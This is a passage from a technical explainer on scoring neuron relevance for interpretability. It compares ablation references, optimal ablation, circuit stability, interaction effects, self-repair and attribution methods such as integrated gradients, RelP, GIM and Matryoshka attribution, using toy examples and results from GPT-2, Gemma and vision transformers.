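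| The source's activation on a chosen second input (a counterfactual input) | Which sources explain why the target responds differently to these two inputs? |

Zero is a natural reference value for ReLU neurons because it means the neuron is off, but it has no such meaning for attention outputs. The average activation may be a value the source never takes. For example, a neuron that is 0 on 90% of inputs and 10 on the rest has an average of 1. Random draws use only activations that actually occur, but the effect must be averaged over many draws.

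Counterfactual inputs can isolate one difference at a time. For example, GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". Changing only the names helps find the neurons that respond to them, because a source neuron that responds only to the form of the sentence has nearly the same activation on both inputs and scores close to zero.

Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that a counterfactual reference removes only part of a source's information, because it preserves whatever the two inputs have in common. The score therefore depends on the second input. In the running example, *t* clips 2*a* + *b* to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose that *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. Source *a* scores 1 if the second input has *a* = *b* = 0, but 0 if it has *a* = *b* = 1, because its activation is then the same on both inputs. Suitable pairs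 of inputs also take work to construct, since they usually have to match token for token, and some tasks may not have any.

### The example with a reference of 1/2

In the running example, *a* and *b* are each active on half of the inputs, so their average is 1/2. The table gives the effect on *t* of silencing *a* alone and then *b* alone, with three references:

| *a*, *b* | Zero | Average (1/2) | Random draw |
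|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1/2 | 0, 1/2 |
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, −1/2 | −1/2, −1/2 |
| Average score | 1/4, 1/4 | −1/4, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Average absolute score | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |

On the input *a* = *b* = 1, the new reference makes no difference. Setting *a* to 1/2 lowers the pre-activation from 3 to 2, setting *b* to 1/2 lowers it to 2.5, and *t* stays at 1 either way.

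The other inputs do give different scores. When only *a* is active, *t* depends on it entirely, so *a* scores 1 with a reference of zero. With a reference of 1/2, the pre-activation falls only to 1, which is still enough to switch *t* fully on, so *a* scores 0. When neither source is active, "silencing" *a* by setting it to 1/2 switches *t* on, so *a* scores −1.

Complete scores also change with the reference. With both sources at 1/2, *t* is already 1, the same value it has on the input *a* = *b* = 1, so the integrated gradients and Shapley scores of both sources fall to 0. For *u* = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), the new reference makes the methods agree. When both sources are between 1/2 and 1, *u* equals *a* + *b* − 1 without clipping, so silencing, gradient times change, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give each source 1/2.

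### Activations the network never produces

In the example, *a* is never 1/2, and *t* responds to 1/2 as if *a* were fully active. Li and Janson call such effects spoofing. Replacing an activation is meant to measure the effect of deleting information about the input, but it can also insert false information. Later layers may then respond as they would to a different input, or the replacement may conflict with the activations of other neurons and put the network into a state it never encountered in training.

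To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson use optimal ablation, which sets a component to the constant that changes the model's output least on average. They find this constant by gradient descent, usually starting from the component's average. No other replacement that ignores the input can have a smaller average effect, because the average effect of a random replacement is a weighted average of the effects of constants. Li and Janson therefore attribute the additional effect of zero, average or random references entirely to spoofing.

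For a hidden target, we can likewise choose the constant for *a* that minimises the average squared change in *t*. When *b* = 1, *t* is 1 whatever *a* is. When *b* = 0, *t* is equally often 0 and 1, so the best constant prediction is 1/2, which we get by setting *a* to 1/4. The average squared change is then 1/8, compared with 1/4 for each of the three references in the table. If the target is the pre-activation and the normalising divisor is fixed, the best constant is always the source's average, and the average squared change is the squared weight times the source's variance. That product is Knittel and Pfister's score, so their method already uses an optimal reference in this sense.

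Li and Janson tested the references on attention heads and feedforward blocks in the smallest GPT-2, with prompts like the one about Mary and John. For the median component, the effect with the optimised constant was 11% of the effect with zero, 18% of that with random draws and 33% of that with the average. The method is designed to produce small effects, so these results don't show that it is more accurate. The component rankings are better evidence. Their rank correlation with the rankings from counterfactual inputs was 0.91 for optimised constants, 0.83 for averages and random draws, and 0.59 for zero.

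Optimised constants are less practical for a dependency graph because the best constant depends on the target neuron, so a single rerun no longer scores a source for all later neurons.

### How much the reference changes in practice

Simpler references, such as zero, remain common. Li and Subramani tested their neuron circuits by setting the neurons to zero, then again by setting them to averages over counterfactual inputs. The losses in accuracy under the two references correlated at 0.86 for circuits from integrated gradients and at 0.80 for circuits from RelP. Switching from zero to the averages hardly changed the average loss, measured relative to silencing random neurons, for integrated gradients and reduced it by about a tenth for RelP. These results suggest that the tests don't depend much on the reference, but they are little evidence about the scores that selected the neurons, because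 those scores used counterfactual inputs throughout.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, changed the reference in the scores themselves. They used integrated gradients to select edges between attention heads and feedforward blocks in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For matching verbs to subjects, counterfactual inputs gave 25 edges, and averages gave 24 of the same ones. For completing a year with a later one, counterfactual inputs gave 16 edges and averages gave 28, including all 16, judging by the reported overlap. The way the average is computed can also change the graph considerably. On the year task, a separate average for each token position gave 33 edges, of which only 14 were among those 28.

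The size of the change to the input also matters. Méloux and colleagues also made counterfactual inputs for the smallest GPT-2 by adding random noise to the token embeddings, with amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The selected edges shifted as the noise increased, and the overlap between circuits was most erratic at an amplitude of about 0.2. This is expected in a nonlinear network.

### Combining scores from many inputs

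Describing the network in general requires combining scores from many inputs, and signed scores can then cancel. With the average reference in the table, *b* scores 1/2 on one input and −1/2 on another, so its average score is 0 even though *t* depends on *b*. With random draws, both sources have an average score of 0. This happens whenever the sources are independent, because exchanging one source's activations between inputs doesn't change how often each combination of activations occurs, so the target's average stays the same.

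Taking absolute values before averaging prevents the cancellation and gives 1/4 in every column. Syed and colleagues do this. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, average the signed scores first and then rank edges by the absolute value of the average, which would drop *b* in this example.

Squaring also prevents cancellation, but gives more weight to large effects. An effect of 2 on a quarter of inputs has the same average square as an effect of 1 on all of them, but half the average absolute value. With both methods, errors no longer cancel either. If the estimated scores of an irrelevant source vary randomly around zero, their average absolute value is positive. Both methods also hide whether a source excites or inhibits the target, so the signed average is worth recording too.

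Taking the median leaves out sources that matter on fewer than half of the inputs. With a reference of zero, for example, *a* scores 1 on one input and 0 on the other three, so its median is 0. For sentences like the one about Mary and John, Méloux and colleagues obtained seven edges by adding up the scores and six by taking the median, and only two edges appeared in both sets.

Dividing each score by the target's activation before averaging can cause another problem, because the result becomes very large when the activation is close to zero. Wu and colleagues found this with a measure that divides a circuit's error in reproducing a model's behaviour by the size of that behaviour on each prompt. A perfect circuit scores 0. On one prompt, a circuit of 31 edges scored 0.27 and a larger one scored about 80. Extreme values occurred mostly on prompts where the model's behaviour was very weak,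 even though the error before division tended to be smaller on those prompts. To avoid this problem with relevance scores, one can sum the scores and the activations separately over all inputs before dividing.

Finally, the average score depends on how often each kind of input occurs. If *a* alone is active on 80% of inputs, its score for *t* averages 0.8 with a reference of zero, and *b*'s can average at most 0.2. If the proportions were reversed, *b* would have the higher score in the same network, and both results would be correct for their datasets.

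### How stable the scores are

Méloux and colleagues measured how much an edge's score varies between inputs. In the smallest GPT-2, they computed each edge's effect exactly by intervening on one edge at a time, and the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. For edge attribution patching, which approximates these effects with gradients, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

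Dataset averages can be reliable despite these figures. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the standard error of an average over 1,000 independent inputs is less than 2% of the mean. But a selection rule keeps or drops each edge based on its score, so small errors can change the graph considerably if many scores are near the cutoff.

Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from the original one, with replacement, and selected the edges again for each. They measured how much the resulting circuits overlapped by the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. The average was 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. It seems unlikely that rewording prompts changes circuits less than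 redrawing prompts from the same collection. The averages don't cover the same tasks, because the one for paraphrases leaves out subject-verb agreement. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 in at least 100 redrawn datasets.

Neuron circuits for single examples vary much more. Li and Subramani compared two levels of detail across six tasks and five models, selecting the top 10% of units for each example. When the units were whole attention heads and feedforward blocks, 89% of a typical example's circuit appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task with integrated gradients, and 78% with RelP. For neurons, the share was only about 4%, and hardly any neurons appeared in 85% of the circuits. Results on the stability of circuits made of heads and blocks therefore don't carry over to neuron graphs.

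In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much the gradient changes when an example is paraphrased. For each of 12 tasks, they took 100 examples with five paraphrases each and computed the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the weights of the smallest GPT-2. The typical distance between the gradients of two paraphrases of the same example was 0.13 to 0.81 times the distance between the averaged gradients of different examples. The sign of each weight's gradient was also fairly consistent across paraphrases. The tasks scored between 0.54 and 0.76 on a measure that is 1 if all five paraphrases agree and averages 0.375 for random signs. But in Pythia-160M, about 80% of the weights scored close to the random level.

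Zhang and colleagues used the directions shared by these gradients to rank attention heads and parts of feedforward blocks. The ranking requires no reference value or counterfactual inputs, although they used counterfactual inputs to test it. In the smallest GPT-2, it was about as good as rankings from edge attribution patching. As the number of paraphrases rose from 2 to 15, its agreement with a circuit that other researchers had found by hand fell slightly, from 0.68 to 0.65 in mean average precision. In Pythia-160M, the method was about as good as edge attribution patching on only six of the 12 tasks.

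### Unstable scores or real differences

Scores can vary between inputs because the method is inaccurate or because the network really uses different neurons. Both occur.

Some of the variation comes from the methods. Edge attribution patching varies more, relative to its mean, than the exact effects it approximates. Li and Subramani found that the neuron circuits from integrated gradients and RelP for the same task had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.16. Both methods used the same models and examples, so differences between inputs can't explain the disagreement. A more accurate score can reduce this variation. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from the same collection and scored the edges with conductance and with the less accurate IG-inputs. The four conductance circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as the four IG-inputs circuits did, and often more.

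Other variation comes from the network. The exact effects in the smallest GPT-2 contain no approximation error, yet they differ from input to input. Wu and colleagues also found circuits for 1,000 individual prompts about subject-verb agreement, written in several sentence templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Random errors would have reduced the overlap within the groups too.

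Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with a method that needs neither counterfactual inputs nor interventions. For sentences like the one about Mary and John, the circuits formed clusters that differed in the signals attention heads received and in how the heads identified the right name. When the researchers translated the task, the model used many of the same components in each language, but often with different signals.

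In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) compared circuits with accuracy on addition problems, which he divided into 64 types by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. For each type, Sun computed the average signed effect of every edge in Gemma-2-2B. Grouping types whose edge scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.6 gave roughly five clusters. Problems with a longer first number were in a different cluster from those with a longer second number, and swapping the two numbers could change accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. A model that had learned that order doesn't matter in addition would treat both alike. These results suggest a real difference in mechanism, but the scores measure changes in the model's performance, so they could differ between easy and hard problems even if the model used the same mechanism for both.

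In the most direct test, Li and Subramani used the Mary and John task and silenced the 256 learned features in Gemma-2-2B that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. Accuracy stayed at 100%. Silencing each example's own top 10% of features made the correct name far less probable. The features that select the name seem to differ between examples, while the shared ones probably represent the form of the sentence. But the individual sets were much larger than the shared one, which could explain some of the difference.

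A crossover experiment could separate the two explanations for any target neuron:

1. Take two groups of inputs, such as two sentence templates, and set aside half of each group for testing.
2. Select the highest-scoring sources for each group, using the same number of sources for both. Repeat the selection on random subsets to see how much it varies within a group.
3. On the test inputs, silence each set of sources in both groups and measure the change in the target.

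If the network uses different sources, each set will have a larger effect on its own group. If the selections differ only because the scores are inaccurate, the two sets should have about the same effect on both groups. Li and Subramani ran a similar test on whole tasks. Silencing a task's own neurons reduced accuracy by 27 to 29 percentage points more, on average, than silencing those selected for other tasks, so the differences between tasks are real. The same test between examples of one task would show how much of the low overlap between neuron circuits is real.

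In the running example, the experiment would work for inputs on which only *a* or only *b* is active. With a reference of zero, silencing the active neuron lowers *t* by 1, and silencing the other leaves *t* unchanged. When both are active, silencing only one has no effect, so the experiment would also have to silence both together.

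## How to score neurons that act together

A relevance score gives each source a single number, so to predict the effect of several sources being silent at once, we have to add their numbers. The sum is accurate only if each source has the same effect regardless of which others are active, which is not true in the running example.

### Why no additive score predicts every silencing

On the input *a* = *b* = 1, with a reference of zero, *t* stays at 1 as long as either source is active, while *u* does so only when both are. Suppose the scores of the silenced sources must add up to the resulting drop in the target. Silencing *a* alone doesn't change *t*, so *a* must score 0, and so must *b*. But silencing both lowers *t* by 1, while their scores add up to 0. Silencing either source lowers *u* by 1, so each must score 1 for *u*. These scores add up to 2, but silencing both lowers *u* by only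 1.

The contradiction doesn't depend on how one computes the scores, so more data or a more exact method won't remove it. One can at best spread the error evenly across the three predictions. Scores of 1/3 each for *t*, or 2/3 each for *u*, make every prediction wrong by 1/3, and any other scores make at least one prediction worse.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a related theorem by Bilodeau and others, which states that methods that are both complete and linear can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model would respond to local changes. The argument from *t* and *u* is simpler and also covers scores that are neither complete nor linear.

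### What one number can describe

Since no number covers every silencing, one has to choose which effect it should describe. These are the options on the input *a* = *b* = 1:

| Question | Score | *t*: *a*, *b* | *u*: *a*, *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would the target lose without this source? | Silencing one source | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| What would this source produce on its own? | Restoring one source | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
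| What would a small change do, scaled up to the full activation? | Gradient times activation | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| What is a fair share of the whole activation? | Shapley value | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| What is a fair share if all sources rise together? | Integrated gradients | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |

Restoring, the reverse of silencing, starts with every source at its reference value and returns one to its actual activation. Kramár and colleagues consider this an equally valid definition of a neuron's contribution, although they use silencing.

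With two sources, the Shapley value is the average of the silencing and restoring scores, so it is the same for *t* and *u*. Reporting the two scores separately distinguishes the two targets. With more sources, the silencing score minus the restoring score measures how much a source interacts with all the others as a group. This difference takes only two runs per source to compute and can show when a single score would be misleading.

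In real models the two scores can disagree substantially. Arora, Acharya and colleagues used each score to rank attention heads and feedforward blocks on 12 combinations of model and task from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked components, replaces the activations of the rest with those from a second prompt, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains, averaged over circuit sizes. Ranking by silencing scored about 1.1, while ranking by restoring scored about 0.3, no better than a random ranking. The two rankings would be identical if the components' effects added up. Most of these behaviours seem to resemble *u*, in that a single component achieves almost nothing by itself.

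### Measuring the interaction

For two sources, the interaction is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects leave out:

I(*a*, *b*) = V({*a*, *b*}) − V({*a*}) − V({*b*}) + V(∅)

where V is the target's activation with only the listed sources active. For *t* this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and for *u* it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. A negative value means that the sources can replace each other, and a positive one that they need each other. With this third number the predictions are exact. One adds up the restoring scores of the active sources and includes the interaction if both are active.

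The equivalent for small changes is a second derivative, but it is zero for both targets here because *t* is flat and *u* is straight around the actual activations. Methods using higher-order gradients also require prohibitive memory and computation, as Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) note in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*.

A third source can hide an interaction. Take a target that any one of three sources switches fully on. While the third source is active, silencing either or both of the others changes nothing, so their interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. Once the third is silent, it is −1. The Shapley interaction index handles this by averaging over every group S of the other sources, much as the Shapley value does:

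Iᵢⱼ = Σ |S|!(n − |S| − 2)!/(n − 1)! · [V(S ∪ {i, j}) − V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S ∪ {j}) + V(S)]

For this target, the index is −1/2 for each pair. For *t* and *u* it stays at −1 and +1, because *c* changes nothing.

The drawback is the number of combinations. A layer of 3,072 neurons has 4.7 million pairs and 4.8 billion triples. If the effects pass through other neurons, every pair needs at least one rerun, and the index needs many per pair. Direct edges need no reruns, so computing the index is realistic for sources that a faster score has already selected. Fifty sources have only 1,225 pairs.

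Direct edges also allow fewer kinds of interaction. If two sources both raise a ReLU neuron's pre-activation, their direct interaction is either positive or zero, because the slope of ReLU never decreases as the pre-activation rises. The redundancy in *t* comes from the upper limit on its activation, which ReLU lacks. Redundancy between sources that support a ReLU neuron must therefore arise between those sources and the neuron, in attention, normalisation or other neurons.

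### Self-repair

In self-repair, later components compensate when an earlier one is silenced. Suppose T = *a* + *r*, where *r* = max(0, 1 − 2*a*) is a backup neuron. When *a* is 1, *r* is 0 and T is 1. Silencing *a* raises *r* to 1, so T is still 1.

The total effect of *a* on T is therefore 0, although *a* supplies all of T's activation in the ordinary run. A graph built from total effects would leave out the edge from *a* to T. The direct effect, measured with *r* held at 0, is 1, so a graph built from direct effects would include the edge. That graph could still omit *r*, because most scores are 0 for an inactive source.

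T takes the same four values when *a* and *r* are silenced in every combination as *t* does when *a* and *b* are, so joint silencing alone can't distinguish a backup from ordinary redundancy. Telling them apart requires recording the other source's activation while *a* is silent. Here *r* goes from 0 to 1, whereas *b* doesn't change.

Edin and colleagues list three known causes of self-repair in language models: backup attention heads, feedforward neurons that erase information, and layer normalisation, which amplifies the remaining contributions when one disappears. They add a fourth, the softmax function that turns a head's attention scores into its attention weights. If the weights for three tokens are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values the head copies from them are 1, 1 and 0, the head's output is 1. Removing the first score moves all the weight to the second token, which has the same value,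 so the output stays at 1. Removing the first two scores moves all the weight to the third token, and the output drops to 0.

Gradients fail here too. If sⱼ is the weight on token j and gⱼ is the gradient of the model's output with respect to that weight, the gradient with respect to the attention score is

sⱼ · Σ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

summed over the other tokens k. When all the tokens with substantial weight contribute equally, the differences vanish and so does the gradient, however large gⱼ is. A neuron that affects its target by changing where a head attends then gets a score near zero.

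To see whether this happens in practice, Edin and colleagues took the most important 1% of attention weights in several language models and counted the cases in which at least two tokens had substantial weight and nearly equal gradients. They found such cases in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. Removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. They selected these cases because they met the conditions of their proof, so the result confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how much it distorts a typical ranking.

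### Interaction-aware backpropagation

Edin and colleagues' remedy, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), still uses a single backward pass but changes three of its rules. Like RelP, GIM treats the divisors in layer normalisation as fixed and uses the half rule, which it applies in attention as well as in feedforward blocks. Unlike RelP, it also recomputes the attention weights at a higher temperature, which makes them more even, before taking the gradient of the softmax.

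For example, suppose the weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, again with values 1, 1 and 0. The ordinary gradient for the first score is about 0.005. At a temperature of 2, the setting Edin and colleagues used, the third token has more weight and the gradient is about 0.015. The higher temperature keeps the gradient from vanishing, but no derivation shows that the gradient equals the joint effect. Edin and colleagues found the rule by trial, looking for the best approximation to joint removal.

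On the benchmark, GIM averaged 2.13 for circuits of edges, against 1.56 for the best version of integrated gradients and 0.93 for edge attribution patching. On a second metric, which ignores the signs of the scores, GIM scored about the same as integrated gradients. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM may mainly be better at separating components that help from those that hinder.

The attention rule seems to contribute little to this. When they scored input tokens and left out one rule at a time, dropping the attention rule mostly changed the results only slightly. On yes-or-no questions with Llama-3.2 1B, a measure of how much the prediction worsens without the top-scoring tokens was 0.69 for the full method, 0.68 without the attention rule, 0.45 without the halving and 0.36 without the fixed divisors. Arora, Acharya and colleagues later compared GIM with AttnLRP, a relevance propagation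 method that leaves the softmax as it is, and found them practically equal for heads and blocks.

GIM also wouldn't help with *t*, because it has no rule for activation functions that level off. Both sources of *t* would still score 0. Even for attention, the joint effect isn't always the right one to estimate. Edin and colleagues assume that any change to a source alters all the interacting attention scores at once, an assumption they call naive. If a source feeds only one of those scores, silencing it does have almost no effect.

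### Scoring a path of neurons together

Another approach scores a set of neurons as a unit. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, look for a path with one feedforward neuron in every layer. When they scored neurons individually with integrated gradients, by contrast, the top neurons clustered in certain layers, and the pattern was almost reversed between two image models with nearly identical architectures.

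Their joint attribution score raises all the neurons on the path from zero to their actual activations at the same time. With F as the probability of the correct class, it is

(Σ wₙ) · ∫₀¹ Σ ∂F/∂wₗ dα

or the sum of the neurons' activations times the sum of their average gradients. The search starts in the lowest layer and in each layer adds the neuron that gives the highest score together with those already chosen.

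The published formula overcounts because it multiplies each neuron's activation by the other neurons' gradients as well as its own. For *a* and *b* as a set, it gives (1 + 1) × 1 = 2 for both *t* and *u*, although silencing the pair lowers each target's activation by only 1. If a path contains one neuron with activation 1 and gradient 1, and another with activation 10 and no effect, it scores 11 instead of 1, so the search can favour very active neurons that have no effect. Multiplying each activation by only its own gradient would fix this. By completeness, the score would then equal the effect of silencing the whole set, which can be measured with one rerun and no integral.

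The search's second weakness is that it scores the first neuron alone. A neuron with a redundant partner in a later layer gets a score of zero by itself, so the search can miss the combinations that joint scoring is meant to find.

Wang and colleagues tested the paths on four image transformers by setting the chosen neurons to zero, which in most of the models means 12 neurons out of 36,864. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points:

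| Neurons set to zero | ViT-B-16 | ViT-B-32 | ViT-L-32 | MAE-B-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most active in each layer | +0.07 | −0.15 | +0.16 | −2.80 |
| Path from an earlier gradient method | −0.50 | −1.24 | −1.41 | −15.67 |
| Path from the joint score | −2.40 | −3.81 | −5.28 | −26.50 |

The joint score clearly finds influential neurons. However, none of the alternatives selects neurons in each layer by their individual integrated gradients, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from scoring neurons jointly. The advantage nearly disappeared in the opposite test, where Wang and colleagues kept five neurons per layer for each class and set the rest to zero. Accuracy was 54.1% when they kept the neurons chosen by the joint score and 53.2% when they kept the most active neurons.

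### Learning scores by testing sets

Matryoshka attribution gives up formulas and trains the scores. Arora, Acharya and colleagues want a ranking in which, for every number k, the top k components preserve the model's behaviour as well as possible. All scores start at zero, and each training step does the following:

1. It draws a random k and a pair of prompts.
2. It turns each score sᵢ into a mask value σ(sᵢ + c) between 0 and 1, where σ is the sigmoid function and c is chosen so that the mask values add up to k.
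3. It runs the model with each component's activation mixed with its activation from the second prompt. The mask value is the share that stays.
4. It measures how well the model still prefers the right answer and adjusts the scores by gradient descent.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues prove that the expected scores after the first step of plain gradient descent are a reweighted form of integrated gradients. Later steps bring interactions into the scores because they depend on which other components already rank highly.

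The result is still one number per component, so the impossibility argument applies to it too. The method avoids the problem because it doesn't predict effects. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so only the order matters. For *u*, the ideal order puts *a* and *b* ahead of *c*. For *t*, it puts *a* or *b* first, and the order of the other two doesn't matter because one source is enough. This order works for finding the smallest set that reproduces *t*, but it would leave an edge out of a graph meant to show everything *t* can depend on.

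For circuits of edges, Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6 on the benchmark's official leaderboard, and the runner-up scored 1.95. The full model scores 1, so these circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does, probably because they leave out components that oppose that answer. This is a problem for a dependency graph, which should include inhibition. Changing the loss to minimise the circuit's distance from the full model lowered the average score from 1.67 to 0.96 on ten tasks with heads and blocks, and small circuits worked as well as before.

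For single neurons, the evidence is mixed. On eight tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, the method of Arora, Acharya and colleagues had an average benchmark score of 6.2, against 1.5 for integrated gradients. Large circuits dominate that average, so they also measured compactness, the share of prompts on which a circuit still favours the right answer, with more weight on small circuits. Integrated gradients averaged 0.60 on compactness, the default version of their method 0.56, and a version trained more on small sets 0.62.

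All these scores measure relevance to the model's output. Using the method for a dependency graph would require training a separate set of scores for each target neuron. At 5,000 steps per set, the number used for single neurons, a graph with 200 targets would take a million training steps.

### Whether a good ranking is enough

Arguably, none of this matters much for drawing a sparse graph, because we only have to choose which sources to keep, and a score can rank them well even if its sums are wrong. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both rank *a* and *b* above *c*, for *t* as well as *u*. Apollo Research wanted its scores for a similar purpose, to tell strong connections from weak ones and so find modules inside a network.

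The compactness results support this view, since a method that divides up activations found small sets of neurons about as well as one that trains on sets. A check by Arora, Acharya and colleagues on two older methods, which learn a separate set of heads and blocks for each circuit size, also supports it. Neither method requires a smaller set to be part of a larger one, yet on average 97% of the smaller set's members were also in the larger set with one method, and 90% with the other. If the best sets are nested like this, a single ranking can produce all of them.

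Even when one ranking gives the best set of every size, it may not be the ranking by Shapley value. Suppose a target receives 3 if *a* or *b* or both are active, plus 1 if *d* is active. The Shapley values of *a*, *b* and *d* are 1.5, 1.5 and 1. The top two, *a* and *b*, together produce 3, whereas *a* and *d* produce 4. In other cases no ranking works. Suppose *d* alone produces 2, *a* and *b* produce 3 but only together, and the target takes the larger of these amounts. The best single source is then *d*, but the best pair is *a* and *b*, so no ranking can give both.

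Even when a ranking puts both sources of *t* at the top, the usual check for false positives would discard them because it intervenes on neurons one by one. Checking the selected sources in groups as well would prevent this. Reading the edge weights as effects also requires more than a good ranking. In NeurFlow, for instance, the correlation between summed scores and measured effects falls as more neurons are removed together.

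The nesting result comes from sets of heads and blocks chosen for the model's output, so it may not hold for the sources of a hidden neuron. A direct test could compute a target's activation for all 65,536 combinations of its 16 highest-scoring sources, with the remaining sources unchanged. For direct edges, this takes only arithmetic. The test would then compare the best set of each size with the set that the ranking selects, and measure how much of the variation across combinations an additive formula explains. For both *t* and *u*, the formula explains two thirds of the variation, and the interaction between *a* and *b* accounts for the rest. If the ranked sets come close to the best ones for most targets, a ranking is enough to choose the edges. If the additive formula also explains nearly all the variation, the scores can serve as edge weights too. If it doesn't, the graph needs to mark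 the interacting pairs.

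## Which scores best predict interventions, and at what cost

A dependency graph implies predictions about how silencing a target's sources will affect it. One way to compare scores is therefore to silence the sources and see which score best predicted the effects. Most such comparisons use the model's output as the target, and the score that does best there may not be the best for edges between neurons.

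### A test on hidden target neurons

Cao and colleagues ran the most direct test, comparing scores on hidden neurons of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and GoogLeNet. They used ten target neurons from ten classes. For each target, they took the 50 image patches that activate it most, knocked out random sets of 1 to 50 neurons in the layer below, and checked how many of the patches remained in the target's top 50 after each knockout. They also added up the absolute scores of the neurons in each set. A score does well if removing the sets with the highest totals replaces the most patches.

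They compared integrated gradients with six other scores:

- Gradient SHAP
- SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input
- saliency, the size of the plain gradient
- guided backpropagation, a gradient that drops negative signals on its way down through ReLU neurons
- relevance propagation
- the knockoff score that Vu and colleagues use in NeuCEPT

Integrated gradients had the highest correlations over the last ten layers of the networks, with Gradient SHAP about level. Knockoffs did poorly, and the other four scores came in between. The near-tie at the top is no surprise, because Gradient SHAP is a randomised version of integrated gradients. Integrated gradients also took less time than Gradient SHAP and SmoothGrad on 50 images across all layers of GoogLeNet. (Cao and colleagues timed everything on an ordinary processor, because the knockoff software doesn't run on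 graphics processors.)

The lower correlation of relevance propagation suggests that the gain came from averaging the gradient over a range of activations instead of taking it at one point. This assumes that Cao and colleagues used the basic rule of relevance propagation, which is equivalent to gradient times activation in ReLU networks.

However, the test suits some scores better than others. Knocking out a neuron sets it to zero, which is also the reference value used here for integrated gradients. Saliency has no reference value, and knockoffs measure information instead of effects. The result is good evidence that a score with a zero reference predicts the effect of setting neurons to zero, but much weaker evidence of how well integrated gradients would predict the effect of setting neurons to their averages.

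The outcome measure records which patches excite the target most, not how strongly they excite it. A source with the same activation on every patch can have a high score against a reference of zero, but removing it changes the target's pre-activation equally on every patch, so the order of the patches stays the same. Only a source whose activation varies between patches can affect this measure. Knittel and Pfister's score, the squared weight times the variance, captures this variation, but it was not among the seven.

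#### Why the correlation falls for larger sets

For single neurons, the correlation between integrated gradients and the change in patches was above 0.6 in every layer tested, and almost perfect in several layers of ResNet50. The correlation was weaker for larger sets of neurons.

If the effects of knocking out neurons simply added up, the correlation would not fall as sets grow, because summing the scores and the effects over the same random neurons leaves their correlation unchanged. The fall could come from interactions between sources, which no sum of separate scores can represent. It could also come from the measure itself, because once knocking out a set has replaced all 50 patches, knocking out more neurons can't replace any more. Cao and colleagues consider the correlations satisfactory for the small sets of sources in their graphs.

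#### Weights alone, and two other selections

Cao and colleagues also tested the simplest alternative, which ranks sources by the size of their weights to the target. For 100 targets in ten convolutional layers, they knocked out the 16 highest-ranked sources under each method. In ResNet50, knocking out the sources chosen by integrated gradients left 8.2 percentage points fewer of the original patches in place than knocking out those chosen by weight, a difference of about four patches out of 50. In GoogLeNet, the difference was 1.3 points, or less than one patch, so the weights were nearly enough to choose the sources between neighbouring layers of that network. Weights can't rank sources more than one layer away, at least in a network without a residual stream.

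Finally, they compared their selected neurons with those from two methods that look for neurons important to the model's output. All three methods selected the same number of neurons, so the overlap is simply the share of neurons in common, averaged over layers and ten classes:

| Methods compared | ResNet50 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| NeurFlow and NeuronMCT | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| NeurFlow and NeuCEPT | 0.49 | 0.56 |
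| NeuronMCT and NeuCEPT | 0.48 | 0.55 |

NeuronMCT, a gradient score, agrees well with NeurFlow even though NeurFlow scores each neuron against hidden targets and NeuronMCT scores it against the output. NeuCEPT differs from both. In a small test on three classes, knocking out groups of NeurFlow's neurons changed the predictions for a bald eagle, a great white shark and a bee. Knocking out NeuCEPT's groups changed only the prediction for the bee.

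### RelP against attribution patching

The rest of the accuracy evidence concerns the model's output. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested how well RelP and ordinary attribution patching predict the results of activation patching. They used 100 pairs of prompts like the one about Mary and John, with the two names swapped in the second prompt. For every layer and token, they predicted the effect of replacing the whole residual stream, the whole attention output or the whole feedforward output. These are the correlations with the measured effects, with attribution patching first and RelP second:

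| Model | Feedforward outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.20, 0.99 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.75, 0.97 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.55, 0.99 | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.67, 0.88 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01, 0.96 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.74, 0.85 |
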